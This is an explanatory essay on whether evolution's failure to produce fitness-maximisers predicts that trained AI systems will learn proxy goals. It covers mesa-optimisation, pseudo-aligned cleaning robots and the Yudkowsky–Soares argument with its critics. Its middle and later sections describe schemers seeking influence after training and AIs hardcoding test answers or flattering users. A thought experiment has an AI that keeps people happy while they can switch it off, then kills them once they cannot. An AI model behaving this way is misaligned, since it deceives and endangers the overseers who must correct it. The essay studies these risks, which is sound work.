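# Would natural selection produce agents that care about fitness? The evolutionary analogy for AI goals and the role of social feedback in misalignment

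## What fitness, training objectives and learned goals are

The evolutionary analogy for AI goals compares natural selection, which shaped people, with training, which shapes AI systems. Selection favoured genes that spread, yet people use contraception. A developer trains an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some objective. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether to expect the finished system to pursue the score, what the developer meant the score to measure, or something that merely correlated with both during training. They also disagree about whether evolution has any bearing on the question. The difficulty is partly one of vocabulary, because "fitness" has an exact meaning in biology and "reward" has one in machine learning, but arguments that move between the two fields often use the words loosely.

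### Fitness and selection

On the simplest definition, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves in the next generation, and a gene's fitness is the number of copies it leaves. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* gives the example of moths in a city blackened by soot. Suppose 1% of a pale moth's offspring survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring. The pale moth's fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. A gene variant that darkens the wings hides its carriers from birds, raising survival to 1.33% and fitness to 4.

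If a population starts with ten moths of each type, after one generation it has 30 pale moths and 40 dark ones. The dark type has gone from 50% of the population to 57%. After seven generations there are 21,870 pale moths and 163,840 dark ones, and the dark type makes up 88%. The mix has changed without any individual moth changing colour.

Real populations do not quadruple for long, because crowding cuts survival. Biologists therefore usually work with relative fitness, which tracks shares instead of head counts. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, give the standard formula for organisms that reproduce without sex:

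$$p_i(t+1) = p_i(t)\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is the share of type $i$ in generation $t$, $w_i$ is its fitness and $\bar w$ is the average fitness of the population. Fitness affects the shares only through the ratios between types. If the pale moths had a fitness of 0.75 and the dark moths a fitness of 1, the pale moths would be dying out and the number of dark moths would stay constant, but the shares would change exactly as before.

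Fitness is also an average, and chance can outweigh it. In a population of constant size, a new mutation with a small advantage $s$ has only about a $2s$ chance of escaping early extinction, a result Smith and colleagues trace to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. A mutation that adds 1% to its carriers' expected offspring therefore has about a 98% chance of dying out early.

Relatives such as sisters and nephews share many of an organism's genes, so a gene that leads its carrier to help them can spread even if the carrier has fewer young. Inclusive fitness measures an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through both its own offspring and its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, describes how W. D. Hamilton, the biologist who introduced the idea in 1964, calculated it. The calculation starts with the organism's own offspring, removes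 the effects of help or harm from others, then adds the organism's effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness. Nieces who would have survived without their aunt's help therefore don't count towards her inclusive fitness.

Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favours a costly act of help:

$$rB > C$$

$C$ is the reduction in the helper's reproduction, $B$ is the increase in the recipient's, and $r$ is their relatedness (one half for full siblings, one eighth for first cousins).

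*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) estimates the terms of Hamilton's rule for a small bird studied near Sheffield since 1994. Most of these birds' nests fail, and some of the failed breeders then help feed another pair's chicks. Each helper adds about 0.292 young males that survive to breed. Average relatedness to the brood is 0.16, so this is worth 0.0467 to the helper in genetic terms, and a small gain from lightening the father's work brings the total to 0.0479. Helping also lowers the helper's own chance of surviving to the next season by an estimated 23 percentage points, a loss of 0.0287 in the same units. The benefit exceeds the loss by about two thirds, but this margin is uncertain. The 95% interval for the extra young males runs from 0.11 to 0.53, and at the low end the benefit would be about 0.019, less than the loss.

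A substantial share of the helpers feed unrelated chicks, and Hatchwell and colleagues find no benefit to the helpers from doing so. The birds recognise relatives by calls learned while growing up, and they follow decision rules that benefit them on average. The result can be explained without assuming that the birds represent $r$, $B$ or $C$.

Inclusive fitness would be an odd thing for a bird to represent or care about anyway, because biologists themselves cannot always define it. As a property of one individual, it makes strict sense only if the effects of different helpers simply add up, which Birch thinks is approximately true under weak selection and unlikely to be exactly true anywhere. Birch also accepts the critics' point that the most general version of Hamilton's rule is close to a tautology. It splits the overall change in a gene's frequency into two parts, much as a state-by-state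 count breaks down the result of a US presidential election.

### Training

An AI model of the current kind is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. The training objective is the score by which a learning algorithm adjusts those weights. When lower is better, the score goes by the name of loss. A training step runs the model on some examples, computes the loss, and works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which a small change would alter the loss. The algorithm then moves every weight slightly downhill:

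$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

A very simple model might have a single weight $w$ whose best value is 4, with loss $(w-4)^2$ and a step size of 0.1. The gradient is $2(w-4)$, so if the weight starts at 0, it moves to 0.8 after one step, 1.44 after two and 3.16 after seven. A large language model has billions of weights, and in the first phase of training its loss measures how badly it predicted the next piece of a text, but training repeats the same operation many times. Unlike the moths, the model itself changes at each step.

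Reinforcement learning covers the case in which the score is a reward for behaviour. The model acts as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each step of what happens, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return:

$$V^R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

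Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the most common methods, the policy tries out actions, and the algorithm then raises the probability of those that preceded a better return than expected. The update rule uses the reward, but the model need not observe it.

Chatbot developers typically apply reinforcement learning after an initial phase of training on text prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers use after this initial training.

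### Learned goals, and what it takes to care

None of these steps writes a goal into the model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose a system was produced for from any goal the system itself pursues. For example, the designer of a bottle cap searched for a shape that keeps water in, but the cap itself does no searching. On this account, whether a trained network pursues a goal at all depends on how it works internally.

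A "learned goal" here means what a trained system or a person steers towards, as shown by their choices in unfamiliar situations. Unfamiliar situations matter because very different goals can produce the same behaviour in familiar ones. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, which in training is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy goal, meaning one that coincided with the rewarded result in past conditions but may not in new ones.

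The proxy becomes visible under a distribution shift, a change between the conditions of training and those in which the system later acts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the dangerous kind of shift with two fractions. The cheese is somewhere other than the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of training mazes and in a larger fraction $\beta$ of mazes after training. If the return is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 1%, a mouse that always heads for the corner falls short of the best possible average return by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best can therefore produce this mouse, which will miss the cheese almost every time when $\beta$ is close to 1. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how often real training would find the corner-seeking policy instead of the cheese-seeking one. That depends on which policies the learning algorithm reaches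 most readily.

A mismatch between the training objective and the learned goal is called inner misalignment. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) stresses that it can arise even when the reward function is perfectly specified. Rewarding the wrong thing is a separate problem, which creates a gap between the objective and what the programmers intended. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of closing that gap the outer alignment problem.

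Here, an agent cares about something if that thing is itself one of the agent's learned goals, so that the agent drops a means to it when the means stops working. A mouse that cares about cheese stops going to the corner once the cheese has moved. We can't tell from a mouse's score in the original mazes whether it cares about cheese, because a mouse that seeks the corner scores nearly as well.

The same ambiguity affects more sophisticated motives. Alex Mallen uses the term "fitness-seeker" for an AI that aims at being selected, or at something close to it such as reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares this type with two others. Schemers want influence after training as a means to some further goal. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims that together yield high-scoring behaviour; *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* mentions hardcoding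 the answers to test cases and flattering the user. All three types could earn the same score, but only the fitness-seeker cares about being selected for its own sake. Even then, an AI can care about its training objective without caring about what the developer meant the objective to promote, such as writing good code.

### The processes under comparison

"Evolution" and "training" each refer to more than one process, and much depends on which ones a writer compares. The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude.

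| Process | What changes | Signal | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on genes | Shares of gene variants in a population | Differences in survival and reproduction | Generations; in humans, seven take about two centuries |
| Learning within a life | An individual's brain, and with it habits, skills and tastes | Experience, including pleasure, pain and other people's reactions | Seconds to decades |
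| Cultural transmission | Which practices, beliefs and norms people hold | Teaching, imitation, prestige, visible success | Days to centuries |
| Training of weights | The numbers inside a model | Gradient of a loss, or reward | Many small steps over hours to months |
| Adaptation within a conversation | The text or internal state a model works from, while its weights stay fixed | Instructions, replies, results of its own actions | Seconds to hours; gone afterwards unless something stores it |
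| Copying or choosing among AI systems | Which models stay in use and serve as the basis for new ones | Test results, sales, users' preferences, success at being copied | Hours in an experiment, months or years in a market |

Researchers were studying how networks could adapt without changing their weights before today's chatbots existed. Hubinger and colleagues cite a network that handled very varied tasks without retraining on each one. Its creators inferred that it was running its own learning procedure.

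Selection among AI systems can come close to textbook natural selection. In the experiment of *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, networks that classify data more accurately produce more copies, and copying errors leave some copies unable to run. A network's expected number of surviving copies is its fertility times the survival rate of its offspring, as with the moths. Markets are a looser case. According to *the selfish machine*, they weed out unsuccessful AIs and preserve the best, but instances of selection differ in how faithfully copies resemble their originals, among other things, so some are only marginal examples of it.

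### Learning dynamics and social feedback

Explanations of how an AI system comes to have the wrong goal usually focus on learning dynamics, which are the ways updates on a single learner's own data and rewards shape its goals. The corner-seeking mouse example involves only learning dynamics, because there is no other agent in the maze. Social feedback is a loop between agents in which one agent's behaviour changes how others respond, and their approval, imitation or competition changes what the first agent learns, does or passes on.

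A related, well-studied process in biology is frequency-dependent selection, where the success of a trait depends on how common it is. *Genetic fitness* takes an example from a textbook by Futuyma and Kirkpatrick. Among bushes that bear a lot of fruit, a few evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, so trunks spread. But growing a trunk uses energy that could have gone into fruit, and once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another. The average plant then leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did, even though selection favoured the fitter type at each stage.

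Learning dynamics and social feedback can shape a single AI system at the same time. A commenter on the same essay gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Early in training, a crude tactic might win against weak opponents, so updates would strengthen it. Once the other networks in the pool have learned to defend against it, the tactic loses and updates weaken it. Each network is updated on its own gradient, but that gradient depends on how the other networks play.

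## The view that selection and training both instil proxy goals

The main proponents of the best-known argument from evolution to AI goals are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that natural selection and AI training are both outside processes that keep whatever scores well, and that such processes tend to produce agents with proxy goals. Social feedback plays no part in the argument. The biological half of the argument is older and comes from evolutionary psychology.

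### Organisms execute adaptations

In the 1980s many researchers who applied evolutionary theory to behaviour assumed that organisms act to maximise their fitness in whatever circumstances they meet. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *The Past Explains the Present* that this gets the causation wrong. Selection on earlier generations determined which genes an organism could inherit, so the conditions it meets during its life cannot have influenced its design. If its behaviour raises its fitness today, that is because today's conditions happen to resemble past ones in the respects its adaptations depend on.

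Tooby and Cosmides also explain why the mistake is tempting. Evolution involves feedback, and so do some brain mechanisms, which steer behaviour until the world matches an internal representation. Because the two look alike, people attribute "evolution's goal" to the organism. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people pursue goals, but they attribute those goals to particular evolved mechanisms. They argue that intelligence doesn't change this, because even conscious planning relies on evolved ways of sorting situations into kinds.

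Their slogan, which Yudkowsky quotes in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, is that organisms are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". His example is the sense of taste, which suits a world where people were close to starvation and ate foods like apples and roast rabbit. People now have the same taste buds in a world of cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

This claim is about the causes of human behaviour, and it leaves open how far that behaviour has drifted from what would maximise fitness. If modern life resembled ancestral life closely enough, adaptation-executers would behave just like fitness-maximisers.

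### Why many drives instead of one

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why evolution didn't produce creatures that want only inclusive fitness. He thinks such a creature is possible in principle. It would eat because it believed that eating leads to descendants, and it would give up sweets once they harmed its chances of reproducing. People sometimes object that it would starve without a hunger drive. Yudkowsky replies that it would eat because it valued reproduction and knew that starving would prevent it.

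One obstacle was that our ancestors did not know how natural selection works. People have understood it for less than two centuries, and biologists worked out inclusive fitness, reciprocal altruism (helping those who are likely to return the favour) and costly signalling (displays too demanding to fake) later still. An agent that tried to maximise its fitness without knowing any of this would do badly.

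Even with the knowledge, the calculation would be slow. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who avoids stubbing its toe only after working out that an injury would slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain does the job at once. Selection has in effect done the calculation in advance, which leaves the brain free to plan, so a creature with good proxies may out-reproduce one that cares about fitness itself. (Economists have modelled this trade-off formally.)

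The other obstacle was that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer, but that result comes too late for it to learn from, so it learns from the pleasant taste. When reasoning evolved, animals used it to plan how to get what they already found rewarding. That took a far smaller change than replacing those rewards with a concept of fitness, and evolution proceeds by small changes to existing designs. The result was many separate desires, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", rather than a single desire for fitness.

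This is an after-the-fact explanation of a single outcome, and nobody can rerun human evolution to test it. It also leaves open the possibility that selection could produce agents that care about fitness. Yudkowsky suggests that another billion years of selection on intelligent creatures might do so.

### The argument in steps

The general argument, which is meant to cover training as well as selection, has four steps:

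1. Selection and training respond to behaviour. A gene spreads because of what its carriers do, and a learning algorithm adjusts weights because of what the model outputs. Neither process has direct access to what the agent wants.
2. Many different goals lead to the same behaviour under past conditions. Wanting sweetness, wanting calories and wanting descendants would all have sent an ancestral human to the fruit tree.
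3. The goals that the process finds first are simple and local. A tongue can detect sweetness immediately, while the link from fruit to descendants takes a theory to see. Once the simple goal produces good enough behaviour, little pressure remains to replace it.
4. Greater intelligence and new technology later create options that did not exist before, and some of these separate the proxy from the target.

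The argument depends heavily on its third step. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, claims that the first solutions a realistic optimisation process finds will score well on its objective without having that objective as their goal. He says there are deep theoretical reasons for this, but the evidence he gives is the human case.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) illustrates the last step with sucralose, a sweetener that contains no energy. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains, ancestral humans who sought energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection left them with a liking for the taste of sugar. Someone who cared about energy would lose interest in sucralose on learning that it has none. Many people buy it because it has none, so they must want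 sweetness for its own sake. Contraception is a better example of a proxy goal reducing fitness, since cutting out sugar may do a modern person no harm.

In the book's parallel for AI, developers train a system to win people's expressions of approval. If the system gained more power over its surroundings, it might find that drugging people produces more of these expressions than helping them does.

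The book also mentions the peacock's tail, which attracts predators and slows escape. But a tail that wins enough mates raises fitness even if it shortens the bird's life. The example shows that the products of selection are hard to predict, which is a separate point from whether an animal's goals depart from fitness.

*AGI Ruin* also draws a lesson from the timing. In its rough chronology, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human capabilities, and even farming did not break the link between what people wanted and what spread their genes. Contraception came much later, during a burst of technological change that was very fast compared with genetic change, while culture and self-reflection were also changing how people behaved. If AI follows the same pattern, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave after the next jump in capability.

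### The argument restated for machine learning

Hubinger and colleagues restate the argument without relying on biology. They call the learning algorithm the base optimiser and the training objective the base objective. Sometimes the trained network itself works by searching among possible plans for those that score highest on some internal criterion. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below") and its criterion the mesa-objective, which is a learned goal in a strict sense. The relation between the two objectives is:

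$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

In the first expression, training picks the weights $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the base objective. In the second, the network picks the policy that scores best on its own goal, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. The first expression contains the policy but not $O_{\text{mesa}}$, so two goals that produce the same policy score equally in training. As a simplification, the formula assumes that the network always finds the best policy for its goal.

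This can happen even when the training data contain enough information to show which goal is right. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button press. But a network that values button presses and a network that values lamplight will both press the button as often as they can and earn the same reward.

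Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its goal agrees with the base objective on past data but not under all later conditions. They describe several ways this can happen, mostly using hypothetical cleaning robots as examples.

| Kind of pseudo-alignment | Why it scores well in training | What ends the good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, by side effect | The robot wants to sweep dusty floors, which leaves them clean | It finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again |
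| Proxy, as a means | The robot wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleaning floors is the easiest way to get it | It finds the soil in a potted plant |
| Approximate | The network cannot represent the objective exactly and pursues a near copy | It meets conditions in which the error matters |
| Suboptimality | The robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and wrongly assumes that cleaning destroys dirt | It learns that the dirt still exists |

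In the last case the robot behaves well only because it is mistaken, so making it better informed makes it worse at its job.

They expect proxies because the simplest goal that fits the training data is probably not the objective itself, which resembles the third step above. But they are much more cautious than Yudkowsky. They call evolution an "evocative analogy" that they don't expect to survive close scrutiny, and they say the conditions under which networks become mesa-optimisers are very poorly understood.

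They also point out that early humans could not see DNA or learn about it from their surroundings, so they would have needed inborn knowledge of their genes to care about them. A language model, by contrast, can read about how developers train language models. This removes one obstacle to caring about the training objective, but a model could know the objective without wanting it.

### Soares's offer

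Some readers object that humans do care about fitness, because people plainly want children. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares (posting as So8res) replies with a thought experiment in which someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build an entity that will maximise the inclusive fitness of your genes. An agent that cared only about inclusive fitness would find this an excellent offer, since its own survival would matter only as a means. Soares expects most people to find it abhorrent.

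He is surely right about that, and the reaction rules out the idea that people are pure fitness maximisers, but it rules out little else. A devoted father who also wants to go on living would refuse, and so would someone who cared substantially about passing on her genes but also cared about other things. People would also refuse if the bargain served almost any single cause they believe in. Soares says he would accept if the new entity pursued what he would want on full reflection, but that few other goals would tempt him.

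Another of his questions is more useful for telling a proxy from its target. If your children were going to move from biological bodies to silicon, leaving their genomes behind, would that destroy almost everything you value about them? If not, you care about the children and not their genes, even though evolution selected for passing genes on. The question applies the earlier test for caring to genes, though it relies on people's guesses about a situation nobody has faced. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss DNA-free children in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, where they allow that a handful of people may really care about propagating their genes.

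A commenter on Soares's essay objects that the target of selection was never well defined. The history of selection fits "spread your genome" and "spread the information that makes you up" equally well, so having digital children might count as a success. Soares anticipates this objection and thinks it makes matters worse. Evolution cannot want anything, he argues, and even if it could protest, people would not change their plans. He expects a powerful AI to be equally indifferent to ambiguities in what humans want. Kaj Sotala and Jacob Cannell object instead that people still largely pursue what selection favoured.

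### From "may differ" to "will differ catastrophically"

Soares himself asks people to debate two conclusions separately. The weak conclusion is that an AI's learned goal may differ from its training objective. The human example is enough to show that this can happen. The strong conclusion is that the goals of a sufficiently powerful AI will differ from its training objective, and that the result will be catastrophic. One example can't show how often a process produces a mismatch, let alone how bad the mismatch will be. *AGI Ruin* answers that human evolution is our only example of an optimisation process producing general intelligence, so anyone who sets it aside should produce equally relevant evidence. That is a good reason to take the example seriously, but the strong conclusion still needs further premises.

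The argument depends on mismatch being the normal result. Yudkowsky and Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", in passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). *AGI Ruin* adds that developers have no general method for putting a chosen goal into a model or for checking that it is there. The philosopher William MacAskill and others criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on evolution at this point in the argument.

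The argument also depends on the mismatch persisting as the AI becomes more capable. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that capabilities will generalise further than alignment, and calls the point at which this happens the "sharp left turn". False beliefs lead to failed predictions whatever an agent's goals, so many kinds of training teach the same skills of accurate thinking. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that fitted the training data but diverges from the intended goal elsewhere. For example, people reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering, but learning about evolution has not made them want to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness.

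The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI will act on its own rather than under supervision, and ends up mostly pessimistic. Evidence may not settle this disagreement in time. Soares says that a model's good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence either way, and he concedes that, if he is right, people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. *AGI Ruin* doubts tests for a related reason, which is that developers have to train systems where failure is survivable and then rely on the results holding where it isn't.

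Another premise is that modest differences in goals become enormous under strong optimisation. Soares argues that concepts which agree in ordinary cases diverge in extreme ones, so an AI that cared about goodness in the way people care about fitness would create a future with little good in it. A comment under his essay offers the counterexample of an exact copy of you that values coffee at $40 a month more than you do. It is hard to believe that you and the copy would become dangerous to each other merely by gaining power. So the premise cannot hold for every difference, and its defenders need to say which ones matter. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, also questions this premise, since an AI with alien drives might still be safe enough to use.

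Finally, the argument needs different goals to lead to human deaths. Soares said on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that an AI that doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends will tend to kill them as a side effect. The book compares this to people who destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land, without wishing the animals any harm. This step depends on the AI being strong enough to overpower humanity, which evolution's failure to produce fitness maximisers doesn't show. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the book's title isn't meant to convey "complete certitude", though they consider extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival.

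Hanson thinks the argument proves too much. Training and selection change human descendants too, so by the same reasoning we should expect our own distant descendants to hold worthless values and to kill anyone weaker. He also doubts that all influence over an AI has to come early, since people might keep rewarding and correcting it for a long time. An unsigned reply beneath his review compares values to an engine's design. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine, but changes by knowledgeable people who want it to run might not. Similarly, beings who value fun can deliberately make successors who value it too. According to this reply, the danger depends on how much control developers have over the goals that training produces.

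## The view that people still pursue what they were selected for

Yudkowsky and Soares take it as settled that people do not pursue what selection favoured. Several writers dispute this, mostly by arguing that selection favoured something else, such as particular traits like caring for one's children, sheer numbers, or social standing. If they are right, the human case is a less worrying precedent for AI than it first appears, and perhaps an encouraging one.

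### Fitness as a measure of selection

Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that writers on AI have mistaken this measure for the target. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for pale wings. One gene has a light and a dark variant, and each moth carries two copies. The breeder starts with 100 moths, and 60% of their copies are the light variant. He breeds only the moths that look pale to him, and each of these passes on 100 copies of the gene.

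| Moths carrying | Number | Allowed to breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light copies | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark copies | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light variant's share rises from 0.60 to 5,400/8,000 = 0.675. The original moths had 120 copies of the light variant and 80 of the dark, so the light variant's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45 and the dark variant's is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

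Both figures depend on the breeder's preference. If he applied the same rule in favour of dark wings, the dark variant would have a fitness of 42.5 and the light one 30. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say the breeder was optimising the moths for fitness. He wanted pale moths, and the fitness figures measure how much his choices helped the light variant. Whatever he selected would by definition have been the fittest. The same equations apply when birds do the selecting, so Sotala draws the same conclusion about nature. Soot favoured dark moths in English cities, cleaner air later favoured pale ones, and no single trait was the target throughout.

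One commenter accepts the arithmetic but rejects the inference from the breeder to the birds. The breeder could pick a colour at random and then decide which moths breed to suit it. In nature the surroundings come first, and they determine which moths survive and reproduce, and so which colour is favoured. This objection seems right, because someone who knows that selection favours survival and reproduction can predict that pale moths will return when the air clears, while someone who knows only that selection has been favouring dark wings cannot.

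Another commenter points out that a learning algorithm, described in as much detail as evolution, has no constant target either, since each step just moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch of examples. So Sotala's contrast between shifting selection and steady training depends partly on describing evolution in more detail than training.

Sotala replies that some shifts are more than a change of tactics. AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, but bacteria benefit from making a toxin at some times and from not making it at others, which he likens to rewarding AlphaGo first for winning and then for losing. The comparison is weak, because the toxin is only a means by which bacteria out-reproduce their rivals. His stronger argument is that AlphaGo could represent a winning board from the start, while our ancestors had no concept of fitness for selection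 to attach a desire to. His critic doubts that even AlphaGo has an overall desire to win and expects it to have many narrower drives for different situations in Go, though nobody in the exchange had looked inside the network to check.

### Whether people kept their drives

Sotala's more important argument concerns motives. He rejects the inference that because selection optimised people for fitness, they ought to pursue fitness, but he thinks a similar inference works for specific motives. Selection favoured caring about one's offspring, and most parents put a lot of thought and effort into keeping their children alive. Selection also favoured sexual jealousy in some circumstances, and people still try to stop their partners from sleeping with others.

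Sotala also disputes that our ancestors had children merely because they wanted sex. Babies die without care, so people must also have wanted children and wanted to protect them. These desires compete with many others, and he thinks people have always weighed them differently as circumstances changed, including circumstances that affect how many children they want. Even computer games appeal to old desires, such as passing the time, enjoying a story, socialising and feeling competent. On this account, someone who chooses not to have children is still acting on evolved desires, but gives some of them more weight than the desire for children.

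If so, training an AI to care about human welfare looks more like selecting people to care about children than like selecting them for fitness. People kept caring about children as they became more capable, so an AI's concern for people might last too. It might even last better, since developers could train for that concern alone, while selection gave people a mixture of conflicting motives. Sotala offers this only as weak evidence and says he is cautious about reasoning from the analogy at all.

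The critic of the moth example agrees that people kept their drives, and says that defenders of the evolutionary argument never denied it. The defenders argue that the same drives now have different consequences. How much the consequences differ depends on the kind of drive. The drives to breathe and blink are hard to separate from the behaviour itself. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death barely specify what to do, so people have to work that out by reasoning, and the answer can change abruptly when the world does. For most of history, nobody could do much towards wiping out a disease. Then, in a very short time by evolutionary standards, people were manufacturing vaccines, coordinating across borders and eradicating smallpox, without having acquired any new desire.

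The critic then applies this to a standard thought experiment about an AI that wants to fill the world with tiny metal squiggles. While people can switch it off, it keeps them happy, because that is the best way to go on making squiggles. Once they can't switch it off, it kills them. An observer would see a helpful system turn murderous, although its drive had not changed.

In reply, Sotala distinguishes a weak conclusion from a strong one, much as Soares does. He accepts that a trained AI may act in ways its developers don't expect, but he doesn't think human history gives strong reason to expect its behaviour to become unrecognisable. He says people from long ago would probably cheer at a story about magicians who destroyed a disease forever. A warrior from a tribal society might despise office life, but he would recognise the love, respect and power that people seek through it. Sotala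 thinks that if an AI carried its drives into new situations in this way, we would generally be happy with the result.

That last step does not follow. The warrior recognises our motives because he has the same ones, which shows that drives can remain understandable to those who share them. An AI that wanted squiggles could also look back on its earlier self and find nothing strange. The comparison would be reassuring if developers had given the AI drives like ours, but whether they would succeed in doing so is in doubt.

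The essayist Gwern objects to this view by pointing to sperm donors, some of whom father hundreds of children and seem unusual only in wanting to. A typical male reader could increase his fitness by more than 10,000% this way while sacrificing almost nothing, and he knows this, yet he ignores the option. Sotala replies that there were no sperm banks when human drives evolved, so selection never favoured an urge to donate. His explanation is probably correct, but Yudkowsky and Soares would give the same one.

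Another reply to Gwern, which Cannell also makes in his own essay, is that falling short of the maximum should not always count as failure. This is a fair point about demanding ways of having more children, but it is weaker for sperm donation, because a man who cared even moderately about spreading his genes would probably give up a few afternoons for it. Some such men may still refuse for other reasons, such as unease about having children they will never meet.

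### Success by numbers

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, keeps fitness as the target but measures it for the species as a whole. He suggests counting copies of the genes that define humans, and says the exact definition doesn't matter. On a scale where an ordinary great ape species scores 1, he puts humanity above 10,000. He thinks it is irrelevant that many individuals leave no children, since that happens in every species and selection depends on it.

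Cannell would count it as a failure if a species became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out. He points out that nobody has found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, but we would expect to find none under several hypotheses. One commenter suggests that intelligence may be so rare that it has had few chances to go wrong, or that intelligent species usually leave biology behind, in which case humans would be the first on Earth to reach that point. Cannell himself notes that we could not be here to look if our own species had failed this way.

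The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre objects that selection promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to total numbers. We can see the difference by putting figures on an example of TekhneMakre's. Suppose that carriers of a certain gene reproduce 1% more than everyone else, but that the gene also does damage, perhaps by making its carriers waste food that others need. Everyone's reproduction, including the carriers' own, falls by 5% times the carriers' share of the population, $p$. Then

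$$w_{\text{others}} = 1 - 0.05p, \qquad w_{\text{carriers}} = 1.01\,(1 - 0.05p)$$

The ratio between the two is 1.01 in every generation, however bad conditions get. If carriers start at 1% of the population, they take over as follows.

| Generation | Carriers' share | Fitness of carriers | Fitness of others | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.009 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 462 | 50% | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
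| 924 | 99% | 0.960 | 0.951 | 0.960 |

By the time half the population carries the gene, even carriers have fewer young than non-carriers had at the start. If a mean fitness of 1 keeps the population steady, a mean of 0.96 would halve it about every 17 generations, unless the survivors benefit from having fewer competitors. The opposite gene, which lowers its carriers' reproduction by 1% and raises everyone's by 5% times the carriers' share, would die out, even though a population made up entirely of its carriers would have a mean fitness of about 1.04.

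TekhneMakre adds that this depends on the species having limited room, and that selection comes closer to favouring greater numbers while a species is expanding. In the example above, though, the harmful gene spreads just as fast in a growing population, because its carriers keep their 1% advantage. The example depends instead on the assumption that the damage falls on everyone equally.

Cannell denies that it would. Real species live in scattered groups with limited interbreeding, so a group full of carriers suffers most of the damage the gene causes. Suppose one isolated group consists only of carriers and another has none. The first reproduces about 4% less than the second, so the gene's share of the species falls. Cannell says that selection on these larger scales keeps such genes in check, and he cites the defences that organisms have evolved against stretches of DNA that copy themselves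 in ways that harm the body.

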